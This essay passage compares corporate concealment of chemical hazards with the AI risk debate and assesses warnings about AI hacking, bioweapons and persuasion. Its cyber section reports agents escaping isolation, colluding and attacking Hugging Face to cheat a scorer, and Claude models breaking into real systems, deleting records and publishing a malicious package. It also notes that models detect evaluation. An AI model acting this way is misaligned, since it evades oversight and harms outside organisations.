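Researchers also gain from finding a possible hazard, because they can publish it and ask for a grant to study it further. A scientist who finds nothing has less to offer a journal or a funder. In 2010 Mark Cope and David Allison called distortion in the service of a good cause "white hat bias". They found that most later papers citing two studies of sugary drinks and weight made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Allison had taken money from soft-drink makers, but anyone can check the finding by comparing those papers with the two studies.

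### Kehoe's rule

At the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, Robert Kehoe argued that the product was too useful to give up because of opinions and should stay on sale unless facts showed that it did harm. Historians call this Kehoe's rule, or the "show me the data" rule.

Kehoe's demand for proof would be fair if someone with no stake in the answer were collecting the data. The European Environment Agency records that the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and General Motors gave the first $130,000 for Kehoe's laboratory, and that he also became an officer of General Motors and a consultant to DuPont. In terms of the rule p × L > C, Kehoe wanted p to be close to 1 before anyone acted, however large the possible loss, and the companies that stood to lose if p rose were paying for nearly all the studies that could raise it.

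In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee that there was better evidence than ever that lead was not a present hazard. When Senator Edward Muskie pointed out that the Public Health Service disagreed, Kehoe answered that nobody in the country had had greater responsibility for the subject.

There is no good evidence that Kehoe secretly believed otherwise, but some of his allies said one thing in private and another in public. In an unsigned editorial in a public-health journal, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, vouched for the petrol's "complete safety". Few readers knew that Ethyl was paying him. A week before the 1925 conference, he wrote to the Public Health Service that he agreed with a government scientist who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

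General Motors also contradicted its own research on alternatives. In April 1925 Charles Kettering and his subordinate Thomas Midgley, who had earlier praised alcohol blends, said that no other material known to science would do the job of tetraethyl lead. Their statement made C, the cost of giving up lead, look much larger than the company had reason to think.

Critics of leaded petrol lost contracts because of their views. Yandell Henderson refused to study it under the industry's terms, and soon afterwards lost contracts with the federal Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil. Clair Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 article, he recommended printing it so that experts could demolish it, but Patterson turned out to be right after the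 article was published.

### The asbestos letters

In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to publish an article on asbestosis. On 1 October Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, the attorney for Johns-Manville, a larger rival, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of extracts, includes Simpson's letter.

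A judge who saw the correspondence in a lawsuit called it a conscious effort to play down the danger for fear of more lawsuits, according to a 1978 news report reposted by Common Dreams (2024). But doctors already knew about asbestosis. Merewether and Price had published their survey five years earlier, and Simpson's letter mentions articles in British magazines. The silence mainly kept the information from American workers, since specialists could already read about it.

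The companies did keep evidence about cancer from the specialists. In 1936 nine of them agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State about $5,000 a year for experiments on asbestos dust. Under the contract, quoted in the notes to the podcast Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making, the companies would own the results and the laboratory would publish them only "if deemed desirable". In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, found lung tumours in eight of eleven mice that had breathed the dust. He proposed leaving cancer out of the report until he could repeat the experiment, which was reasonable with so few animals. He died in 1946 without repeating it.

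Two years later the companies received a new draft. In a confidential letter, another manufacturer, Keasbey & Mattison (1948), thanked Brown for his comments on it and accepted an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom on 11 November. The companies decided to have the references to cancer removed, and the version published in 1951 had none. Doll's study of the Rochdale workers appeared four years later.

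Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, adds that many of the industry's insurers took part, and concludes that hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. That conclusion is probably too strong, because governments hardly acted on asbestosis even when the evidence was public. But publishing the finding in eight of eleven mice would have given other scientists a reason to look for cancer in workers a decade sooner.

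### The PFAS papers

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal papers from DuPont and 3M with what scientists had published about PFAS. The table shows some of the contrasts (C8 is PFOA).

| Period | Inside the companies | What DuPont or 3M told others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1961–1970 | Chemicals used with Teflon enlarge rats' livers at low doses; C8 is "highly toxic when inhaled" | Nothing about these results |
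| 1980–1981 | Two of eight babies born to exposed workers have eye or face defects; a rat study reports eye changes | Employees hear that C8 is about as toxic as table salt, and that DuPont has no evidence of birth defects from it |
| 1990–1991 | C8 causes testicular tumours in rats | A draft press release denies any known ill effects in people at the levels detected |
| 2006 | DuPont's own study of its workers has found more kidney cancer deaths than expected | DuPont asks the EPA to announce that PFOA has no known effects on human health |

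In 1978 a DuPont doctor found unusually high liver enzymes in many of the people who worked near Teflon. The company had two laboratories run the tests, and they used different definitions of "normal". DuPont chose the more generous definition and decided that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

Gaber and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the industry knew PFAS were toxic forty years before public-health researchers did. The 1970 report was about poisoning at high doses, while the later research linked much lower exposures to disease. The companies also did not hide everything, since in 1980 the medical director of 3M published the finding that workers' blood contained these chemicals. However, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes that 3M had found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, more than twenty years before other scientists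 reported PFOS in wildlife around the world.

DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to PFOA (also called C8), but it misled them by presenting this as a precaution and not telling them about the two babies born with defects. The suspicion that PFOA had caused the defects was probably wrong, since the scientists who studied residents around Parkersburg found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects. But DuPont also kept quiet about tumours in rats that matched one of the cancers those scientists did link to PFOA.

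The 39 papers came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who had sued DuPont and had reason to collect documents that helped his case. But the EPA also accused the company of withholding evidence of risk. DuPont settled in 2005, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and spend $6.2 million on environmental projects. Products that depended on PFOA were bringing in about $1 billion a year, so the settlement equaled less than a week of sales.

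### The glyphosate review

In 2000 the toxicologists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, published a review of Roundup in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that it posed no health risk to people in normal use. In a 2015 email, which lawyers suing Monsanto released in 2017, the company scientist William Heydens suggested that staff write a new paper and that outside experts edit it and sign their names. He recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

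The journal retracted the review in late 2025. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, doubted that the three named scientists had written all of it, and suspected that they had received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. He also objected that they had relied on Monsanto's unpublished cancer studies and left out other cancer studies that existed at the time. Bayer replied that the review had acknowledged Monsanto's help. The review thanked company scientists for their support, but did not say that they had written any of the text.

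Monsanto's files show concern about tests the company had not done. In 1999 James Parry, an outside expert the company had hired, reported that glyphosate might damage genes and recommended further experiments. Heydens wrote that Monsanto would not do these. The company maintains that later tests answered the concerns. In 2003 Donna Farmer, a Monsanto toxicologist, warned a colleague against saying that Roundup did not cause cancer, because the company had not done the necessary tests on the full product.

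These emails contradict the review's confidence, but nobody has found a hidden study in which glyphosate caused cancer in people. The retraction therefore removes one argument that glyphosate is safe, but it is not evidence that glyphosate is dangerous. It also does not affect government scientists' large study of American pesticide applicators.

Glyphosate's defenders have a similar complaint about IARC. Aaron Blair, who had defended epidemiology against Boffetta's criticisms, chaired the 2015 panel that called glyphosate a probable carcinogen. Reuters reported in 2017 that Blair had known of unpublished results from the applicator study that showed no link with lymphoma. He testified that these results would have lowered the panel's estimate of the risk. IARC's rules exclude unpublished data, so Blair didn't break them, but the panel reached its verdict without the best evidence. Soon after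 the decision, Christopher Portier, an adviser to the panel, signed a contract with lawyers who went on to sue Monsanto, and he had earned about $160,000 from it by 2017. Portier says the money came too late to have influenced the panel.

### How manufacturers fight a warning

Funding research is the most respectable method. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 reviews by people with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that the smoke was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. Companies can get such results without fraud by choosing the question, the comparison group and the scientist. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites internal papers on a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

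A similar count for bisphenol A is harder to interpret. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reported that 94 of 104 government-funded animal studies had found effects at low doses, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies had. The gap strongly suggests that something besides the chemical affected the results, but it doesn't show which results were wrong, because the two sets of studies also differed in design.

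Manufacturers also demand certainty, as Kehoe did, which can delay action for decades if the disease develops slowly. They dispute measurements, too, because every study of past exposure depends on estimates that a hired expert can attack. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* describes consultants who questioned the criteria for diagnosing asbestos disease, which affects how many victims are recorded and how many are compensated. An honest critic who makes the same objections will usually say what result would change their mind, and will want somebody to do the study.

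Finally, a manufacturer can call the warning a scare. Hansen and Tickner think this is partly a deliberate strategy, and cite leaked documents in which companies planned to recruit scientists and media experts in case someone linked their products to a hazard. That strategy may explain some of the 84 complaints Hansen and Tickner rejected, but many people also call a warning a scare because they believe it is one. Companies are not the only ones who use the tactic. Mazur describes how supporters of fluoridation, most of whom had nothing to sell, persuaded commentators that their opponents were extremists, and how psychologists diagnosed an "anti-scientific attitude".

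### Motive as a test of truth

A manufacturers' campaign against a warning isn't good evidence that the warning is true, because manufacturers lose just as many sales to a false warning and have an equally strong reason to fight it. In 1977 the Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of diet foods, bought newspaper advertisements against the ban on saccharin, and the ban was a mistake. The apple growers and their publicists were also largely right that the press had exaggerated the danger of Alar.

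Elizabeth Whelan of the American Council on Science and Health gave the sceptics' reply in 1989, in a passage reprinted with The Wall Street Journal's extracts. She wrote that her critics objected to her conclusions rather than her funding, and that anyone could win a debate without discussing the science by saying that the opponent took industry money. Her logic is sound, because a biased source may be right, and a reader who assumes the opposite of whatever it claims will often be wrong. But if a source would have called a product safe regardless, its saying so gives the reader no reason to believe it. Its data and arguments still count if other people can check them.

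Hidden findings are a different kind of evidence, because a company that buries a result shows that it took the result seriously. In the earlier invented example, ten out of 100 flagged chemicals were dangerous. Suppose manufacturers fight 90 percent of true warnings and 85 percent of false ones. Suppose also that internal findings contradicting a company's public statements come to light for 30 percent of true warnings and 3 percent of false ones.

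| What someone learns about the manufacturer | Chance that the warning is true |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% |
| It is fighting the warning | 10.5% |
| It hid findings that contradict its public statements | 53% |
| Nobody has found any such findings | 7% |

A finding is not proof of harm just because a company hid it, as DuPont's secrecy about birth defects shows. Hidden evidence also varies in how directly it shows harm. The mouse experiments at Saranac gave direct evidence of cancer, whereas Monsanto's emails mostly revealed who had written a paper and which tests the company had not done.

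The same test applies to people who give warnings. Andrew Wakefield led the 1998 *Lancet* paper on the measles vaccine and autism. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's makers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000, which the paper did not mention. The money was a reason to check the work, but it did not refute it. The stronger evidence came from Nicholas Chadwick, a research student in Wakefield's laboratory, who had tested samples from the children for measles virus and found none. Wakefield left those results out.

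How often manufacturers hid findings is unknown, and hidden findings are probably a weaker sign that a warning is right than the record suggests. Most of these papers became public through lawsuits, and people mostly sue over products that already look dangerous. Nobody has searched the files of the cranberry growers or the saccharin makers as carefully.

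## How chemical history is used in the argument about AI

People who fear AI often compare it with asbestos, tobacco or PFAS, whose makers withheld evidence of harm, while those who think the fear is exaggerated point to predictions of famine and poisoned wastelands that did not come true. Each group has picked the cases that suit its conclusion, much as the European Environment Agency and the American Council on Science and Health did with chemicals.

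Chemicals are one of several precedents used in the argument about AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not chemicals. Vermeer chose these four because influential people had already proposed borrowing their rules for AI.

### Asbestos, forever chemicals and company files

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. He said that it was everywhere although nobody had knowingly installed it, and that by the time people regretted it, it might be "too hard to get it all out" (Berkman Klein Center, *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?*, 2019). The next year he limited the comparison to AI in health care that is "done wrong" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). In one of his examples, MIT students changed a few pixels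 in a picture of a cat, and Google's software classified it as guacamole with full confidence. The fault is real, but the students could demonstrate it immediately, whereas asbestos takes decades to cause cancer.

The writer Cory Doctorow also compares AI to asbestos, but he has a different fear. In a passage quoted in *AI is the asbestos of the web*, he predicts that firms will replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs, and that later generations will have to remove it.

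The fullest comparison is a 2026 essay called *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* Its main concern is small harms that add up. Somebody may notice if a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant outright. A program that always ranks certain applicants a few places lower may do as much damage over the years, but none of them could prove that they missed out on a job because of it.

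The author draws the main lesson from the Red Book of 1983, which separated measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it. In the 1970s, American agencies had reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they extrapolated to low doses in different ways, and both industry and campaigners sued them. The author wants AI policy to make the same separation. When a company calls a model fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how far its choice of tests determined that conclusion.

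The essay's chemical history is one-sided. The author includes birth defects among the harms DuPont found, although scientists who studied residents around Parkersburg found no probable link. The author also treats Roundup's effects on health as established, and describes the fight over artificial sweeteners without mentioning that the warning about saccharin was wrong. This makes the essay weak evidence that AI is doing hidden damage. It does not weaken the proposal to separate tests from decisions, because that would help identify false alarms as well as true ones.

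In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew a narrower lesson from industries that held back evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a safety bill covering frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Researchers at ExxonMobil had forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt about the danger of their products even though their own research confirmed it. Their 1998 settlement with American states cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

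Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have different motives. They argue that the builders of a product know the most about it, so governments should require disclosure, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders check the companies' claims. In a 2024 index, leading AI developers scored on average 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use. Bommasani and colleagues also count pesticide regulation as a success, because agencies review toxicity studies and can re-examine a product later without crippling farming. The dispute over glyphosate suggests a flaw in that approach, since regulators relied heavily on the manufacturers' own tests.

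This is the best use anyone has made of the chemical record in the AI debate, because the advice is sound whether or not the warnings are true. Disclosure would have revealed the tumours in the Saranac mice, and it can also help to clear a harmless product. It is fairly cheap, too. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. (Zittrain advised on the report, and the author of the forever-chemicals essay cites him, so these are not three independent opinions.)

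### The search for an AI Cassandra

In 2017 Clarke and Eddy asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had argued for years that a machine much smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity unless its makers gave it the right goals from the start. Clarke and Eddy compared such warnings with those of engineers who feared that the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* would fail, as they did in 1986. Yudkowsky told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act.

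The *Challenger* disaster is a poor match for warnings about AI, because engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, while nobody has seen a superintelligent machine. The blogger Bayesian Investor thought Clarke and Eddy's book described Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but exaggerated the support for them. They wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, within seventy years. According to the blogger, fewer than half of experts expected this.

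Yudkowsky has since used historical examples himself. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, he and Nate Soares cite Chernobyl and the *Titanic* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to show that people in charge dismiss disasters they consider unthinkable. Both disasters happened, so they can't show how often people were right to dismiss a possible disaster.

### One more false alarm

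James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dismisses fear of AI as one more panic and thinks every earlier one was mistaken. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, Lewis adds that exaggerated fear leads to rules that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. But Lewis accepts that global nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence, so at least one such fear was justified.

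In *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), Toby Young argues that educated people enjoy warnings of catastrophe because the remedies would create jobs for them on committees and in institutes. He writes that "Palantir is the new Union Carbide", meaning that campaigners now hate a data company as they once hated a chemical company. But Union Carbide deserved much of that hatred. In December 1984 its subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been warning about the plant since 1982.

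Young also thinks AI companies need no new rules to make them careful, since a rogue system would destroy its maker's business. But the prospect of ruin does little to restrain a company when it is decades away. Asbestos did bankrupt Johns-Manville, but only in 1982, 47 years after its attorney had agreed to keep quiet about asbestosis.

Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version of the sceptics' argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). In his account, thinkers first show that a technology could in principle destroy civilisation. Some of them then describe vividly how it might happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, although nobody has settled the argument. He thinks the error is always the step from "possible" to "soon".

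The sceptics' examples are a mixed lot.

| Warning | Who calls it a failure | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass famine in the 1970s | Lewis, Landau-Taylor | Famines killed a few million people, far fewer than predicted |
| A pandemic that kills tens of millions (2019) | Lewis | Covid killed 7 million by official counts; WHO estimates about 15 million by the end of 2021 |
| Bombing will wipe out European civilisation (1932) | Landau-Taylor | Bombers wrecked many cities, and people rebuilt them |
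| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable (1972) | Landau-Taylor | Rich countries made industry clean up |
| No summer ice in the Arctic by 2014 | Young | The ice remains, but covers over a third less sea than in the 1980s |

The famine forecast was badly wrong, but the pandemic forecast was close to right and shouldn't be on the list. The bombing forecast resembles many chemical warnings because it identified a serious danger but exaggerated its size, as Landau-Taylor acknowledges.

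The pollution forecast is a case of the prevention paradox, in which a warning looks mistaken because people acted on it. Landau-Taylor writes that the normal operation of industry could solve the problem, but also that most wealthy countries ordered the improvements. If governments had to order them, clean rivers are poor evidence that the danger was imaginary, though the claim that pollution would make the world uninhabitable was always far-fetched.

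How long the public keeps listening to a warning doesn't show whether it is correct either. Mesothelioma appears about forty years after exposure to asbestos, so people who stopped heeding that warning after thirty years would have stopped too soon. Landau-Taylor agrees that people need to judge each prediction on its technical merits. The pattern is a reason to start with a lower estimate of the risk, but the final estimate has to depend on the evidence about AI.

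### The charge of crying wolf

In December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo dismissed fears about AI by saying that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world. Defenders of the warnings reply that hardly anybody did. Victorian doctors suspected that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one electrocuted a lineman in 1889, but neither group predicted extinction. In 2008 some people did fear that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists investigated and agreed that there was no danger.

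Many leading AI researchers, by contrast, share the public's fear. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Landau-Taylor, though a sceptic, found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the end of the First World War, which supports part of this reply.

The reply is wrong if it means that experts had never before predicted a catastrophe on this scale. Paul Ehrlich, who forecast famines for the 1970s, was a biologist at Stanford. In 1983 Ehrlich, the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists wrote in *Science* that a large nuclear war might darken and cool the Earth so much that they could not rule out human extinction. That claim remains untested because no such war has happened. Expert support therefore distinguishes warnings about AI from warnings about trains, but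 not from warnings about overpopulation.

A second charge is that people have already wrongly predicted disaster from particular AI models. A favourite example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. Anyone who counts that warning as a failed prediction of disaster repeats Green and Armstrong's mistake with asbestos, which was to judge an exaggerated version of the claim.

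Critics also cite proposals to regulate AI models that turned out to be harmless. By the rule p × L > C, guarding against an unlikely harm can be sensible, so a call for precaution isn't a forecast that the harm will happen. Even so, each strict rule proposed for a harmless model makes the next proposal less persuasive. Critics have a stronger complaint about warnings that give no date, because these can never be proved wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, did give a date range. In 2023 he expected machines to become smarter than people within five to twenty years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043.

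Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the people who make it, which rarely happened with chemicals. CBS News reports that some in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating the risks to help the business. Amodei replies that the concerns are genuine. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 he rejected the idea that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom, though he admitted there were problems of trust.

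The nearest chemical precedent is DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. It endorsed international limits on them in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop production. DuPont hoped to profit from substitutes, but the warning about the ozone layer was still true.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Benzene is the same molecule it was in 1897, so a study of workers from the 1940s is still useful. AI companies, however, replace their models within months, and the forever-chemicals essay accepts that minor changes can alter a model's safety. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* compares machine learning with drugs such as modafinil, which keeps people awake although its label says the mechanism is unknown, but every modafinil tablet contains the same molecule that was tested in the trials.

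This difference favours neither side, since sceptics can't infer that later models are safe because those of 2019 were harmless, and people who give warnings can't assume that a fault in one model will persist in the next. But it makes the dispute harder to settle. Asbestos companies could always reply that a study described conditions they had since improved. AI companies can make the same reply every few months, and sometimes it is true.

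Many AI warnings also concern systems that nobody has built, so there are no exposed workers to study. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Suppose extinction requires that the makers fail to give the AI the goals they intend, that the AI can defeat humanity, and that no earlier accident makes people stop. If each condition has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is one in eight; at 10% each, it is one in 1,000.

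Chemical history favours the sceptics on whether the warning about superhuman AI is true. Bommasani and colleagues object that nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do terrible damage. They are right, but physicists had a well-tested theory of fission. Chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974, before anyone had measured ozone loss, could also rely on reactions studied in laboratories. No theory of superhuman AI is nearly as well tested.

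The same difference supports acting early, as the people giving the warnings want. Leaded petrol would have been easiest to stop in 1922, before refineries and car makers depended on it. That supports cheap early measures, such as independent tests, more clearly than it supports a halt to AI development, which would cost far more than switching from leaded petrol to an alcohol blend would have.

The comparison with chemicals is weakest for harms that come from misuse or from an AI system's own actions. The sceptics' best argument about chemicals, that most people received tiny doses, has no equivalent for these harms. If a billion people use a system and one in ten million of them wants to cause a massacre, a hundred people are looking for help with mass murder, even though the average user is harmless. Tests are also less reassuring for AI. Testing asbestos doesn't change how dangerous it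 is, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. They add that individuals can choose not to smoke but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. These differences favour the people giving the warnings, but they only remove a reason for comfort and don't show that any such harm is likely.

How easily people could undo a mistake with AI depends on how a company releases the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off in an afternoon, while PCBs will stay in the sea for decades. This difference supports the sceptics, but it no longer holds if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy.

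Finally, Landau-Taylor observes that civilisation has not been destroyed, but nobody could have written the essay if it had been. Suppose that ten technologies had each carried a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity. People would still have had a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would have counted ten false alarms. The record therefore can't show that the risk of extinction is low, and it gives no reason to think the risk is high.

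Smaller catastrophes leave survivors who can report them. The famines forecast for the 1970s would have killed hundreds of millions of people but left billions alive, so the failure of that forecast is a fair point against confident predictions of disaster. To judge how much it should count, someone would have to collect such forecasts without knowing how they turned out, as Lawless did with many of his technology scares, and include the ones that came true.

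## AI warnings judged by the same features

"AI is dangerous" covers many separate warnings, and a single verdict on all of them would be as useless as a single verdict on all chemicals. Four of the most prominent warnings are that AI will carry out cyberattacks, help people make biological weapons, secretly change what voters believe, and wipe out humanity. There is now a lot of evidence about cyberattacks but very little about extinction.

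### Cyberattacks

In 2018, 26 researchers led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin warned that AI would make hacking cheaper by doing work that then needed skilled people. Models at the time were far too weak to test this warning.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break through a simulated company network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models got through the hardest one in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*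 (2026).

The conditions resembled a high-dose animal test. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is strong evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't show how often the public version could break into a real company with a security team.

AI models have also broken into real companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports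 that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to cheat and went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

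In September 2026 Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic then searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

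In July Anthropic called these closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with increasingly clear signs that the internet was real and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and a willingness to do harm to finish it.

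The claim that AI can hack without human help is therefore vindicated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accepts it, as the title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* shows. AI has also done some damage, but all the break-ins described here happened during developers' own tests, just as the worst chemical exposures happened in factories. In both cases the remedy is obvious. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet.

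No one yet knows how much damage criminals will do with these models. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a notice from late 2026, warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so anyone can check the warning at the end of 2028.

### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate committee there was a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. One way to test this warning is to see whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work.

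Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, all had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

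Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the group with AI and 12 percent of the group without it to succeed. They overestimated the beginners, and probably the AI too.

But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who thought beforehand that such an effect had a 50 percent chance of being real should lower that estimate only to about 40 percent after the null result, by the same arithmetic as for studies of chemicals.

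Some results also suggested that AI helped a little. More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 could not turn beginners into virus makers, but it does little to rule out a modest effect.

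The trial is much weaker evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, but newer systems built for biology make this mistake less often. In the hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest network, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every completed run, so the first result would have been false reassurance about OpenAI's models in general. The trial also tested only beginners, and trained biologists are better able to notice a model's mistakes.

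Until somebody repeats this trial with current models, the warning about biological weapons should count as undecided. Even if the probability is low, the possible loss is large enough to justify filters on dangerous questions.

### Covert persuasion

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) starts from this forecast and checks what has happened since.

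Altman was right about AI's ability to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with world-championship debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems changed people's minds more, even when the human experts chose the subject, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

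However, the people in such experiments have agreed to a conversation with someone who wants to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what people fear. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

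Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

This looks like the difference between hazard and risk. AI is very persuasive, but the covert chatbot could deliver only a small dose because people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. This explanation fits the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues, who traced AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly and found that coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A chatbot that is hiding its purpose can't send pages of argument about a subject the user hasn't raised.

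Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstated the danger to democracy, and they seem right. Suppose half of a country's voters used a chatbot that secretly favoured one side, and it could sway only the half of those users who disagreed with it. If it moved 1 percent of them, that side's share of the vote would rise by a quarter of a percentage point. That could decide a very close election, but only if votes changed as easily as opinions about a policy, which is unlikely.

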